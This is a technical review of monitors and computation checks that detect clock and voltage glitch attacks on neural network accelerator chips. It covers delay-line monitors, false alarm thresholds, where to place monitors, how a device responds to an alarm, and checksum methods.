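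A voltage drop makes the edge reach the marks later but leaves the clock unchanged. If the gates become 30% slower, the edge needs about 2.1 ns to reach the minimum mark. The clock still falls after 2 ns, before the edge gets there, so the alarm goes off.

The monitor's reading is available within the cycle that the glitch disturbed, so a monitor that detects a voltage drop in the high phase can raise the alarm before the next rising edge, when the flip-flops would store a late result. If the attacker moves a rising edge forward, the flip-flops may already have stored a wrong value, but the chip can still stop it from spreading.

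The monitor calibrates itself when the chip starts up. It first uses a ring oscillator to roughly measure the clock's high phase, then adds delay in smaller and smaller steps until the delay line matches it. The smallest steps are about 7 picoseconds. Calibration takes between 7 and 26 cycles, depending on the clock, and at 250 MHz it took 15 cycles, or 60 ns. The monitor then keeps making small corrections so that gradual ageing and temperature changes don't cause false alarms.

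In tests, the monitor raised an alarm when the researchers heated a chip from 25 to 122 °C at 1,200 °C per minute and when they rapidly cooled it to −11 °C. When they warmed the chip from −40 to 125 °C at 2 °C per minute, the monitor adjusted and did not raise an alarm.

The monitor from He and colleagues adjusts as the chip ages, which is a clear advantage over the time-to-digital converters in the previous section, whose readings drifted. But it would probably also adjust to a slow voltage drop, even though the protected logic would still get slower. A replica circuit with a fixed setting does not have this problem. He and colleagues do not report a test with slow undervolting.

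### What the Rice monitor detected

A single monitor detects nine of the twelve types of clock glitch. The other three change only the low phase of the clock, which this monitor does not measure. A second monitor that measures the low phase detects them.

He and colleagues tested a pair on chips made in a 65-nanometre process, using glitches of 500 picoseconds (ps) on a 250 MHz clock. They ran 100 trials for each glitch type and acceptance window. The pair detected all twelve glitch types when the window was 400 ps or less. When the window was 500 ps or more, it could no longer distinguish the eight types with a changed duty cycle or shifted phase from normal irregularities.

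The other four types, added pulses and skipped cycles, set off the alarm at every window setting. A skipped cycle merges three phases into one, which is always longer than the maximum. An added pulse cuts one phase into three, so at least one edge falls far from where it should be. The monitor detected added pulses of 100 ps even when the window was wider than the pulse.

A faster accelerator would need a tighter window. The multiplier blocks in the FPGA accelerator that Salami, Onural and colleagues undervolted ran at 666 MHz, with a high phase of about 0.75 ns if the clock was high for half the cycle. Half a nanosecond is an eighth of a cycle at 250 MHz but a third of one at 666 MHz. The Rice monitor can measure clocks from 2 MHz to 1.26 GHz, which includes 666 MHz, but the published detection tests do not show how narrow its window could be at that speed without causing false alarms.

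For the voltage tests, He and colleagues lowered the clock speed to 100 MHz. The monitor detected a 120-millivolt (mV) drop lasting 9 ns and a continuous 60 mV ripple on the supply. The slower clock probably made these changes easier to detect. With a window of 0.4 ns on either side, the gates must slow down by 25% to trigger the alarm at 250 MHz. At 100 MHz, the high phase lasts 5 ns, so a slowdown of about 9% is enough.

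The 9 ns dip also covered most of the 10 ns cycle. A 4 ns dip could fall entirely within the low phase, where a single monitor would miss it. A pair of monitors should detect it, because one of the two delay lines is always measuring.

Each monitor takes up 1,500 square micrometres (µm²), so a hundred would need 0.15 square millimetres. The designers also wrote software that builds the monitor from standard gates for a given process and clock range. This makes it practical to place many on one chip. The test chip had no computing circuit for the monitors to protect, so the tests show which glitches they detected but not how many faults they would miss during a calculation.

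### Turning time into voltage

*A 54µW Design-Agnostic Clock, Voltage, and EM-Pulse Fault-Injection Attack Detection* (Ray, Ghosh and colleagues, Purdue University, 2025) describes a detector that measures the clock with much less power. A small current builds up a voltage while the clock is high, so a longer high phase gives a higher voltage. Two comparators check that this voltage lies between a lower and an upper limit. A matching circuit measures the low phase.

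A separate detector responds to how fast the supply voltage changes, so it uses almost no power while the voltage is steady. Ray and colleagues argue that a clock monitor alone may miss a voltage glitch that disturbs the calculation but not the clock. The Rice monitor can catch some of these glitches because a voltage dip slows its delay line along with the logic, but a small or very short dip may not slow the line enough to push the measurement outside the acceptance window.

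On a 65-nanometre chip running at 100 MHz, the Purdue clock detector caught every added pulse and skipped cycle in the tests. Its results for moved edges depended on the width of the glitch:

| Type of glitch | Widths detected in all 100 trials | Widths missed |
|---|---|---|
| Added pulse, skipped cycle | 0.16 to 4.8 ns (all tested) | None |
| Duty cycle changed, edge early | Up to 1.6 ns | 66 to 68 of 100 at 2.4 ns, all from 2.8 ns |
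| Duty cycle changed, edge late | From 2.4 ns | All up to 1.2 ns, 70 to 78 of 100 at 1.6 ns |
| Phase shifted, edge early | Up to 2.8 ns | 76 to 82 of 100 at 3.2 ns, all at 4.8 ns |
| Phase shifted, edge late | From 1.2 ns | All up to 0.3 ns, 80 to 87 of 100 at 0.6 ns |

For early edges, the width appears to mean how much of the shortened phase is left, so a small width is a severe glitch, while for late edges a large width is severe. The detector caught the severe glitches and missed the mild ones. Ray and colleagues consider this acceptable because the encryption circuit on their chip was more sensitive to the severe glitches.

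An accelerator may have less time to spare than that encryption circuit. If an early rising edge shortens a 5 ns low phase to 2.4 ns, the cycle lasts 7.4 ns instead of 10. The example chip needs 7.5 ns, so it would make an error, but the Purdue detector missed about two-thirds of the duty-cycle glitches of this width. A designer would have to compare the detector's limits with the accelerator's critical path before relying on the detector.

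In the Rice monitor's tests, the glitches were 500 ps wide, and 400 ps was the widest acceptance window that still caught all of them. Ray and colleagues treat that 400 ps as a glitch width when they report that their detector handles glitches four times as wide, at 1.6 ns.

At 50 MHz, the Purdue clock detector used 28 microwatts (µW) and the Rice monitor used 300 µW. The voltage detector added 1.27 µW. It responded within 0.9 ns of the start of a glitch and detected 200 mV drops that lasted 4 ns, so it looks better suited to short dips than the monitors that average over a whole cycle. But because it responds to the rate of voltage change, it is unlikely to react to slow undervolting.

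### Sampling the clock with a faster clock

A 2022 detector, made in a 5-nanometre process, samples the clock signal 64 to 144 times per cycle and compares the pattern of highs and lows with the normal one. A frequency-locked loop generates the sampling clock. This loop is an oscillator with a feedback circuit that keeps its frequency at a fixed multiple of another signal's frequency, here 16 to 36 times that of the monitored clock. It produces four copies of its output, evenly spaced in time, so the detector takes four samples in each cycle of the sampling clock.

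With a 40 MHz clock, the detector could register changes as small as 3.125% of a cycle, or about 0.8 ns. He et al. acknowledge that this method can recognise all types of clock glitch, but object that the detector is too large and uses too much power to be replicated across a chip. They add that needing so many samples severely limits the clock speeds it can monitor. Taking 64 samples per cycle requires 2.6 billion samples per second at 40 MHz, but would require 43 billion at 666 MHz. The detector also gives little protection against voltage drops, because it checks the shape of the clock rather than the speed of the logic.

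| Monitor | Process | Clock speed in detection tests | Power | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 65 nm | 250 MHz for clock glitches, 100 MHz for voltage | 487 µW at 250 MHz | 1,500 µm², twice that for a pair |
| Ray and colleagues | 65 nm | 100 MHz | 54 µW at 100 MHz | 3,750 µm² with voltage detector |
| Frequency-locked loop | 5 nm | 40 MHz | 802 µW at 40 MHz | 4,800 µm² |

The raw area of the frequency-locked design understates its relative size because it uses a 5-nanometre process, which fits far more circuitry into the same space. After correcting for this, He and colleagues estimate that it is about 540 times the size of one of their monitors. A chip could fit one such detector at its clock input, but could hardly fit dozens across an accelerator.

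Microchip sells a simpler monitor, the *Clock Glitch Monitor*, which compares each clock period with the previous one and reports an error if it is much longer or shorter. It does not report small changes, because temperature and voltage affect its own circuits. The monitor checks the clock of the FPGA's system controller, so a neural network accelerator that runs on a different clock would need its own monitor.

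### A neural network that reads clock traces

Voltage glitches can also leave traces in the clock signal. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data*, Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise these traces. They disturbed the power supply of an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 16 MHz and recorded its clock with an oscilloscope. Of 10,488 attempts, about 93% left the program's result unchanged, 6% reset the device and 1.35% changed the result.

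The network received 500 measurements per trace, about four per clock cycle, and sorted each trace into one of three groups: no glitch, a glitch that left the device running, or a glitch that reset it. It classified 99.20% of traces correctly: all of those without a glitch, 99.91% of those with a glitch that left the device running, and 96.82% of those with a reset.

These results come from an easier task than a real monitor would face. Before training, Gambra and colleagues removed many traces, leaving only glitches within a narrow band of strength and resets caused by much stronger ones, so the network did not have to classify the cases in between. It also learned to recognise glitches rather than faults, since harmless glitches had the same label as those that changed the result.

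The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because only about 450 of the recorded traces contained no glitch. Even if the network had classified all of them correctly, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7% per trace. Each trace covered 8 microseconds, so a 3.73-millisecond calculation, like InceptionV1's in *Derailed*, would fill 466 traces. At 0.7%, that would mean about three false alarms per image.

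Gambra and colleagues analysed the traces afterwards and name real-time detection as a future step. That would need dedicated hardware, because a network of the size they describe performs roughly 260,000 multiplications per trace. A Cortex-M4 that did two per clock cycle would need about 130,000 cycles to evaluate a trace that covers only 128, so it could not keep up even if it did nothing else. The experiment is good evidence that voltage glitches can affect the clock signal, but a delay line can detect them with far fewer resources.

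### Generating the clock on the chip

A chip can also keep many clock glitches from reaching its logic by using a phase-locked loop, an on-chip oscillator that follows an external clock without copying its edges. The loop compares its own edges with the external ones, averages the difference over many cycles and gradually adjusts its speed.

Suppose the loop corrects 1% of the timing difference in each cycle. If one external edge arrives 3 ns early, the internal clock moves by only 0.03 ns, and a 10 ns cycle shrinks to 9.97 ns. If all later edges are early too, the internal clock eventually catches up, but it spreads the change over hundreds of cycles, none short enough to cause a timing violation on the example chip. An added or missing external pulse has a similarly small effect in a well-designed loop.

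This filtering works less well against slow or sustained tampering, because the loop is designed to follow lasting changes in the external clock. Researchers have raised the output frequency of the clock generators on AMD's FPGAs by up to 68% despite the filtering. On the example chip, that would shorten the cycle from 10 ns to about 6 ns. A replica circuit would still detect this, since it tests the clock that reaches the logic.

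A phase-locked loop also doesn't help if the attacker can change the clock after it leaves the loop, as in the FPGA experiments of Ordoñez and Yang, or if software can set the clock speed, as in the *Lightning* attack on graphics processors.

During a voltage drop, the logic needs more time, but a phase-locked loop with a steady output still delivers an edge every 10 ns. One solution is to make the clock slow down with the logic. In *Mitigating Power Supply Glitch based Fault Attacks*, Singh, Kar and colleagues built a circuit that shifts the clock edges during a supply glitch so that an encryption circuit keeps working correctly. They demonstrated it on a 130-nanometre test chip.

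On the example chip, the critical path needs about 10 ns at 0.8 V, right at the limit. If the clock circuit lengthened the cycle to 11 ns during the voltage drop, the result would arrive in time. The circuit has to react while the affected cycle is still running, so it may respond too late to help with a very short drop.

*GUARD* combines detection and protection on a 28-nanometre chip. A pair of time-to-digital converters checks the clock for signs of clock and voltage glitches, and a built-in protection mechanism switches on when needed. An accelerator with such a circuit would run at full speed except when the monitor raises an alarm, so frequent false alarms would slow it down.

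## How are alarm thresholds, monitor positions and responses chosen?

A monitor must detect glitches without raising an alarm for the voltage changes that a neural network accelerator causes in normal operation, even though the two can be about the same size. The designer must decide how large a change triggers the alarm, where on the chip to measure it, and what the device does next. These choices depend on each other. For example, a device that only repeats a calculation after an alarm can tolerate many more false alarms than one that shuts down.

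### Voltage drops from the accelerator's own work

When thousands of multipliers start on the same clock edge, the chip's current jumps and its supply voltage drops, which engineers call a droop. *DeepStrike* measured this effect by running three layers in sequence beside a delay-based sensor on an FPGA. The sensor's reading stayed around 90 between layers and fluctuated far more during the convolutions than during max pooling.

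Voltage droop is deeper on chips whose cores work in step. In *Graphcore Shows More WoW at ISSCC*, James describes this effect in Graphcore's accelerator, whose 1,472 cores all switch between computing and exchanging data together. To reduce the droop, Graphcore bonded a second piece of silicon to the chip, filled with capacitors that supply charge when the current jumps.

The most detailed figures for GPUs come from *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026). It includes an industry laboratory's measurements of a GPU whose supply voltage fell by up to 28% during ordinary work. In its simulations of an Nvidia A100 running two language models, matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's work, lowered a 1 V supply by 45 to 103 mV in one model and by 55 to 120 mV in the other.

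| Event | Voltage drop | Duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU under ordinary workloads | Up to 28% | Over 200 ns in the published trace | Measurement |
| Matrix multiplication on an A100 | 45 to 120 mV | Mostly swings of 33 to 100 ns | Simulation |
| Language model BERT on linked chiplets | Up to 39% | Not given | Simulation |
| Glitch that the Rice monitor detected | 120 mV | 9 ns | Measurement |
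| Glitch that the Purdue detector detected | 200 mV | 4 ns | Measurement |

The 39% comes from *ReVolt* (2026), which simulated an accelerator built from several small chips and treats it as the worst case for an unmanaged design. The Rice figure comes from He and colleagues, whose chip used an older process, so the comparison is approximate. The simulated GPU figures also seem to include the steady voltage drop from the wiring's resistance, and a monitor calibrated under load would measure only the rest. Even so, a monitor sensitive enough to detect a 120 mV glitch might well go off during an ordinary matrix multiplication.

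The injected glitches in the table are several times shorter than the workload's swings, so a monitor might be able to tell them apart by speed, but not always. The wiring and capacitors that carry the normal supply current also slow down a glitch applied at the circuit board. And when a hostile customer on a shared FPGA draws a burst of current, the resulting drop is physically the same as a workload droop.

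Phones have the same problem on a smaller scale. Yuzawa and Tomizuka (2026), in *Mitigating Compiler Fusion-Induced Power Bursts in Mobile NPU Inference*, measured the current of a Sony phone while its neural processor classified images. The compiler had merged many of the network's layers into one large block, and during that block the current peaked at 3.12 A, 2.6 times the average. When battery voltage is low, such peaks can make the phone slow down to protect itself, even without an attack. The researchers measured at the phone's power input, so the voltage on the chip may have behaved differently.

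### How many false alarms are acceptable

A monitor that checks every clock cycle makes an enormous number of decisions. Suppose an accelerator runs at 500 MHz and takes 4 ms per image:

checks per image = 500,000,000 per second × 0.004 seconds = 2,000,000

If the owner accepts at most one false alarm per million images, the chance of a false alarm at each check must stay below

1 / (2,000,000 × 1,000,000) = 5 × 10⁻¹³

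Even then, a camera that classifies 30 images per second would raise a false alarm about every nine hours. In Nabhan and colleagues' noisy tests, the false alarm rate was about one in 2,000 cycles, a billion times too high for this purpose.

If the voltage noise follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the designer can calculate the alarm limit from the noise's standard deviation, a measure of its typical size. The table shows how far the limit is below the normal voltage, counting only voltage drops.

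| Accepted false alarms | Highest rate per check | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One per thousand images | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.1 |
| One per million images | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.1 |
| One per million images, 100 independent monitors | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.7 |
| One per billion images | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.0 |

If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 mV, the limit for one false alarm per million images would be 71 mV below normal. Lowering the limit by only another 9 mV would make false alarms a thousand times rarer, because the probability of a deviation in Gaussian noise falls rapidly as its size increases.

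Real supply noise does deviate that far. Noise is approximately Gaussian when it is the sum of many small, independent causes, but the multipliers in an array are not independent, because the same clock starts them all together. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, drops of more than 100 mV occurred twice in every run of the language model. If the standard deviation were 10 mV, a Gaussian model would predict a drop that deep about once in 10²³ checks. An alarm set at 71 mV would go off at least twice per run.

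Resonance also produces large voltage drops. The inductance and capacitance of a chip's power wiring give it a natural frequency, about 35 MHz in the A100 model. A load that switches on and off at that frequency pushes the voltage a little lower each time. In the simulation, a 10 W change in power at the natural frequency caused a deeper drop than a 100 W change at a much lower frequency. The two language models had swings mostly between 10 and 30 MHz, close enough to the natural frequency for resonance to affect the voltage.

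Measuring the false alarm rate is therefore safer than calculating it from a standard deviation. If an accelerator processes three million images without a false alarm, its owner can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one per million. At 4 ms per image, this test takes three hours and twenty minutes. Confirming a rate below one per billion would take a single chip nearly five months. The result holds only for the tested network, temperature and chip, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the test with the most demanding networks, at the extremes of temperature and on aged chips.

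A designer could also raise the alarm only after two bad readings in a row, but a 4 ns glitch covers just two checks at 500 MHz and might affect only one. Requiring two monitors to agree filters out noise that affects them separately but does little against droop, which tends to reach both.

### Limits that follow the workload

An accelerator's controller tracks which layer is running, so it could give the monitor a different limit for each layer. Suppose a delay-based monitor normally reads 90, but reads 86 during pooling and 74 during convolution. A single limit for the whole network would have to be below 74 to avoid false alarms. With separate limits, the monitor could raise an alarm below 84 during pooling and below 72 during convolution, so it would catch a glitch that lowers the reading to 80 during pooling.

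This does not help the convolutions, and an attacker who knows the limits would glitch while the chip is noisiest. The arrangement helps most if a sensitive step is also quiet. The comparison of the final scores is a good candidate because it needs no multiplications, although the voltage may still be recovering from the previous layer's droop when it starts.

Some accelerators will need variable alarm limits because they change their supply voltage on purpose. *PowerFlow-DNN* (2026) describes software that chooses a voltage for each operation of a network in advance and switches at the boundaries between operations. A monitor with one fixed voltage limit would raise false alarms during some of these planned reductions. The same software could plan the alarm limits along with the voltages, but the stored limits would then need protection too, because an attacker who could change them could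 prevent a glitch from triggering the alarm.

On a GPU, the natural unit for setting a voltage limit is the kernel, a program the GPU runs as one piece of work. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) proposes that the main processor predict the lowest safe voltage for each kernel and set the GPU's supply accordingly. It also notes that large voltage drops often occur while a kernel is running. A limit chosen per kernel would therefore have to allow for that kernel's largest drop, even if the voltage is steady the rest of the time.

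Another approach is to make the droop smaller, so that a tight limit no longer causes false alarms. Jiang and colleagues staggered the start of each group of threads on the simulated GPU by a few clock cycles. This reduced the voltage drop from about 100 to 60 mV in one set of matrix multiplications and from about 70 to 50 mV in another, while increasing the running time by roughly 0.7%. Yuzawa and Tomizuka split the phone's large merged block into smaller ones, which reduced the peak current from 3.12 to 1.94 A and made each inference about 4% slower. *Proactive power management based supply regulation with online learning* reports a 59% reduction in the worst droop on a test chip with accelerators, where a small neural network helps manage the supply.

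These researchers wanted to save energy or prevent crashes, and none of them tested a glitch monitor. But a monitor is much more likely to distinguish an attack from the chip's own droop when that droop is 60 mV rather than 100 mV.

### When the safety margin is already gone

Leaving spare time between the end of a calculation and the next clock edge uses extra energy. Jiang and colleagues estimate that raising the supply voltage to tolerate a 10% droop increases a GPU's power use by about 20%. Engineers therefore try to run chips closer to their limits, often using monitors. IBM's *Deterministic frequency boost and voltage enhancements on the POWER10TM processor* describes droop sensors that slow the processor's cores when the voltage falls. With this protection and a program that adjusts the clock to the workload, the processor can run up to 15% faster and at a core voltage up to 10% lower.

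This leaves a smaller margin for an alarm. On the example chip from the earlier sections, the critical path fails at about 0.80 V and the replica circuit raises the alarm at about 0.83 V.

| Normal supply | Drop that triggers the alarm | Drop that causes a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 V | 0.17 V | 0.20 V |
| 0.90 V | 0.07 V | 0.10 V |
| 0.87 V | 0.04 V | 0.07 V |

A voltage droop of 0.06 V caused by the workload does not trigger the alarm at a supply of 1.00 V. At 0.87 V, it triggers the alarm without causing a fault, and a slightly deeper droop causes a fault without an attack. According to *Faults That Fortify*, the likelihood of a fault grows exponentially as the margin shrinks, so losing the last few hundredths of a volt raises the risk most.

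Low voltage also makes a monitor less representative of the circuit it protects. Maras and colleagues warn that at 0.4 to 0.5 V, tiny manufacturing differences between transistors cause very large differences in delay. A replica circuit may then be much faster or slower than a multiplier beside it, even at the same voltage.

Some designs go further and accept errors. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) deals with chips that slow down over ten years of use. The usual remedy is to raise the supply by 10 mV whenever the critical path no longer finishes in time, but a higher voltage makes the transistors age faster, which soon requires another increase. To avoid this cycle, the paper allows some timing violations and relies on the network to tolerate them. On such a chip, a replica circuit tuned to fail before the critical path would trigger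 the alarm constantly.

The accelerator that Boutros and colleagues attacked poses the same difficulty when it is overclocked, because its final scores can contain errors before its accuracy drops. A monitor there can at best count timing violations and warn when there are more than usual. An owner who needs protection against glitches should keep enough margin for the chip to compute correctly during the worst voltage droop it causes itself. Otherwise, an alarm can't distinguish an attack from normal operation.

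### Where to put the monitors

Voltage varies across a chip. Capacitors in and around the chip absorb sudden changes, but Boutros and colleagues note that they help less the further away they are. A busy multiplier array can therefore pull down the voltage around itself while a monitor at the edge of the chip registers little change. Slower drops spread across the whole chip, so a few monitors are enough to detect them.

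The experiments on neural networks point to four places:

- **Multiplier arrays.** They often have the least spare time and cause the deepest local droop. A monitor in the middle of the array is more useful than one beside it.
- **Weight buffers.** The on-chip memory may have a supply line of its own, as on the boards that Salami, Onural and colleagues tested, and a monitor on the logic's supply would not notice a drop there.
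- **The final comparison.** A single fault here changes the label, as Malik, Aydin and Aysu showed with their attack on argmax.
- **The control logic.** When its paths began to fail in the overclocking tests, the accelerator could not finish its work.

For clock glitches, a monitor's position in the clock network matters more than its distance. A chip distributes its clock through a branching tree of wires and amplifiers, and a monitor near the root cannot detect tampering further along a branch, so each part of the accelerator with its own clock needs its own monitor, connected at the far end of the branch.

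He et al. suggest arranging monitors in a chessboard pattern, with half measuring the clock's high phase and the other half the low phase. This covers every type of clock glitch without a pair of monitors at each position. However, the arrangement can miss a short voltage dip that reaches only one monitor if the dip falls in the phase that monitor does not measure.

The published areas make large numbers of monitors look affordable:

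| Monitor | Area of 10 | Area of 100 | Power of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, 65 nm, tested chip | 0.015 mm² | 0.15 mm² | 49 mW at 250 MHz |
| Rice, 28 nm, layout only | About 0.004 mm² | About 0.04 mm² | Not given |
| Purdue, 65 nm, tested chip | 0.038 mm² | 0.38 mm² | 5.4 mW at 100 MHz |

An extra 49 mW would be negligible on an A100, which can draw 400 W, but would add about 5% to the power use of a one-watt camera chip. These figures exclude the wires that collect the alarms and the work of calibrating monitors that do not calibrate themselves. False alarms may be the bigger problem, since every extra monitor is another source of them and designers most want monitors in the noisiest places.

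Several monitors together can also show where a disturbance comes from. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) describes 36 ring-oscillator sensors spread over an FPGA in rows of four, next to an encryption circuit. During an attack with power-wasting circuits, the researchers averaged the sensors' slowdown in each row to find the affected row, then compared the left and right halves of the chip. This method located the circuits in every position they tested. A cloud provider could use it to find the customer responsible. In an attack through the main supply line, the sensors would probably show the whole chip slowing down.

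### What to do before the answer leaves the chip

An alarm is useful only if the device reacts before anyone acts on the wrong answer. After most glitches, it has plenty of time. If a glitch hits halfway through a 4 ms inference, the label comes out 2 ms later, which is a million clock cycles at 500 MHz. The device has the least time when a glitch hits during the final comparison, because the label may leave the chip a few cycles later.

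A short delay at the output gives the device time to respond before it releases a faulty result. Moini, Kansagara and colleagues (2023) point out that the length of the delay depends on how long the response takes after the monitor detects the voltage drop. Their encryption circuit had to delay the result of every addition, but an image classifier needs to delay only its label. Ten cycles would add 20 ns, far too little for a user to notice. A language model would have to delay each word, and a device that learns would have to delay every change to its stored weights.

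The table compares the possible responses for a camera that classifies 30 images per second with a network of 50 equally long layers. In this example, a reset reloads 100 megabytes of weights at one gigabyte per second.

| Response | Time it takes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer | None | No result for this image |
| Repeat the layer | 0.08 ms | The layer's inputs must still be in memory |
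| Repeat the inference | 4 ms | Fails if the glitches continue |
| Reset the accelerator | At least 100 ms | Misses three images |
| Go to a safe state | Until someone or something ends it | The service stops |
| Log the alarm | Almost none | Does not stop the wrong answer |

The camera has 33 ms per image, so it could repeat the inference several times and still keep up. Repeating a single layer is faster but riskier, because a late alarm may come after the damage has reached the next layer, and many accelerators reuse the memory that held the earlier inputs. Before repeating anything, the device should check the weights in its memory against a stored checksum, since a second run with damaged weights would give the same wrong answer.

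Repeating the computation after a false alarm may also set off the alarm again at the same point, because the same image causes nearly the same droop. Running the repeat at a lower clock speed avoids this by giving the logic more spare time, and it makes a second glitch less likely to succeed.

The alarm can be more sensitive when the response is less disruptive. If a false alarm leads to a repeated inference, one per thousand images slows the camera by only 0.1%. If it leads to a reset or a shutdown, one per million may be too many. A device could therefore have two thresholds, a sensitive one that triggers a repeat and a less sensitive one that triggers a reset.

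Responses designed for other purposes do not always suit a neural network. Slowing the chip down during a droop, as POWER10 does, prevents further errors but does not remove one already stored. When Jiang and colleagues ran programs with strong power swings on A100 hardware, its threads fell out of step, which they take as a sign that the GPU's own protection had activated. They estimate that this happened only after three to five swings, or roughly 100 ns, when the voltage had already dropped by more than 100 mV.

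*Voltage regulator assisted lightweight countermeasure against fault injection attacks* (2020) describes how encryption chips can stop working when a sensor detects tampering. It proposes using the on-chip voltage regulator to weaken the glitch and adding a circuit for "infective" computation, which scrambles the output after a fault so that an attacker can learn nothing about the key. Scrambling the output would be useless for a classifier, because it would produce a wrong answer, which is what the attacker wants.

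The safe state depends on the application. A door with face recognition can stay locked if there is another way out. A car cannot brake hard whenever its camera's monitor raises an alarm, so it needs a second sensor or a slower, controlled stop.

### Alarms that an attacker triggers on purpose

An attacker can exploit any response that interrupts the device by triggering alarms deliberately. If each alarm makes the accelerator repeat a 4 ms inference, 250 well-spaced glitches per second can keep it from ever finishing, even if none of them changes a computed value. If the device locks itself after ten alarms, an attacker can lock it with ten glitches.

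A lockout protects against an attacker who needs many attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues quote a success rate of 1.4% per attempt. At that rate, if every attempt sets off the alarm and the device locks after the tenth, the attacker has about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once. Without a lockout, the chance would rise to 76% after a hundred attempts. Because a locked device gives no answers, the owner has to decide whether a wrong answer is worse than a missing one.

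Responding to alarms adds little risk of lost service when the attacker has the device, because someone who can glitch the supply can also cut it. Permanent responses are an exception. If a camera erases its keys or needs a technician after ten alarms, a few seconds of tampering causes days of lost service, so a lockout that ends automatically after a few minutes is usually better.

On a shared FPGA, a customer without physical access to the board may still be able to trigger a neighbour's alarms. Provelengios and colleagues treat causing faults and denial of service as two uses of the same power-wasting circuits. A monitor makes denial of service easier, because a voltage drop too small to cause a fault may still trigger an alarm. The provider can respond by locating the source of the drop and removing that customer's circuit, while the victim's accelerator continues at a lower clock speed.

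Removing a customer automatically would sometimes punish an honest one. Boutros and colleagues found that clock gating, a common way of saving power by stopping the clock of idle circuits, can cause voltage drops strong enough to disturb a neighbour when a large circuit switches back on. A customer with an efficient, honest design could therefore look like an attacker. A log of when each alarm occurred and which circuits were active would help the provider distinguish honest customers from attackers, particularly if the provider slows the suspected circuit and checks whether the alarms stop before removing the customer.

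## Can checks on the computation reveal faults directly?

A computation check tests the calculated numbers instead of the voltage or the clock. It works the same way whether a wrong number came from a voltage drop, a short clock cycle or a manufacturing defect. It also raises no alarm when a voltage drop leaves the numbers intact, which is a great advantage on an accelerator whose own workload can lower the voltage as much as an attack does. Its drawback is that it covers only the step it was designed for, whereas one voltage monitor can warn of faults in many circuits.

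### A cipher beside the network

In 2023, Maji, Lee and colleagues at MIT and Northeastern University presented a chip that combines a check on its data with an unusual kind of monitor. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* describes the chip, a 28-nanometre accelerator with 16 processing elements for smart cards that recognise their owner's thumbprint. The researchers call it the first custom neural network chip with built-in detection of fault attacks.

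The chip reads its weights from external memory, so an attacker could corrupt them on the way in. To detect this, the researchers use the last bit of each 8-bit weight as a parity bit. They set it so that the weight contains an even number of 1s, and a single flipped bit then makes the count odd. For example, if the first seven bits are 0110100, which has three 1s, the last bit is 1.

Two flipped bits in the same weight would go unnoticed, so the researchers also encrypt the weights with Craft, a lightweight cipher. Any change to the encrypted data scrambles the bits that come out of decryption. They arranged the data so that the scrambling reaches all 64 weights in a block, and each weight then has a 50% chance of passing its parity test by luck. The chance that the whole block passes is

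0.5⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁰

The parity bits need no extra memory because they replace the last bits of weights. Changing the last bit of a weight changes it by only 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the replacement barely reduced the network's accuracy. A separate 64-bit cryptographic checksum for every block would have taken 12.5% more memory. The same circuit also checks the thumbprint data.

Encrypted parity cannot detect a wrong multiplication, because the chip has already decrypted and checked the weights by then. To detect faults in the arithmetic, the chip keeps the cipher running while the network computes. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), a survey from the same MIT group, describes how the cipher repeatedly encrypts and decrypts an internal value, which should return to its starting point after a fixed number of rounds. The cipher also has parity bits for every four bits of this value.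 If the parity bits stop matching the value, the chip raises an error flag and does not go on to the next unit of the network. It can then repeat the faulty operation, and it alerts the user if errors keep occurring.

Maji and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses to attack the chip's weights, input and computation 100,000 times each, and the chip detected every attempt. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to clock glitches, and according to the survey, all three million attempts were detected. The protection added 5.9% to the chip's area, compared with 104% for an earlier encryption chip that duplicated its circuits for protection. It also increased the energy for one multiplication and addition by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules, which is a lot for a smart card.

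Although the running cipher consists of arithmetic, it is a monitor, much like a replica circuit. A fault in the cipher suggests a fault in the network, but the cipher does not test any of the network's numbers. Ciphers suit this job because one wrong bit soon changes the whole internal value. But the multipliers can fail when the cipher does not. If the cipher needed 6 ns per clock cycle and the multipliers needed 7.5 ns, a cycle cut to 7 ns would corrupt the network and leave the cipher intact. To prevent this, a designer has to make the cipher's slowest path at least as slow as the multipliers'.

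Another gap, according to the survey, is that a precisely aimed fault can hit one component without affecting the cipher. This gap matters more for lasers and narrow electromagnetic pulses than for glitches on a supply or clock that the whole chip shares.

### A checksum for a matrix product

A check that does test the network's numbers has existed since 1984, when Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced algorithm-based fault tolerance. It compares two ways of calculating the same sum. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying matrices, so a small example covers the main case (semicolons separate the rows):

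A = [1 2; 3 4]  B = [5 6; 7 8]  C = A × B = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these two sums by B predicts the column sums of C:

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62
4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The columns of C do add up to 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a glitch turns the 43 into 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, which reveals the fault.

A similar test on the rows can locate the error. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of C should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. With the wrong entry, the second row adds up to 97. Together with the column test, this places the error in the second row and first column, and subtracting 4 corrects it. *V-ABFT* (2026) finds the position within a row by adding a second sum that multiplies each entry by its column number. This method works only if each row contains at most one error. A glitch that hits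 a wide array of multipliers may well cause several, so recalculating the product is safer than correcting it.

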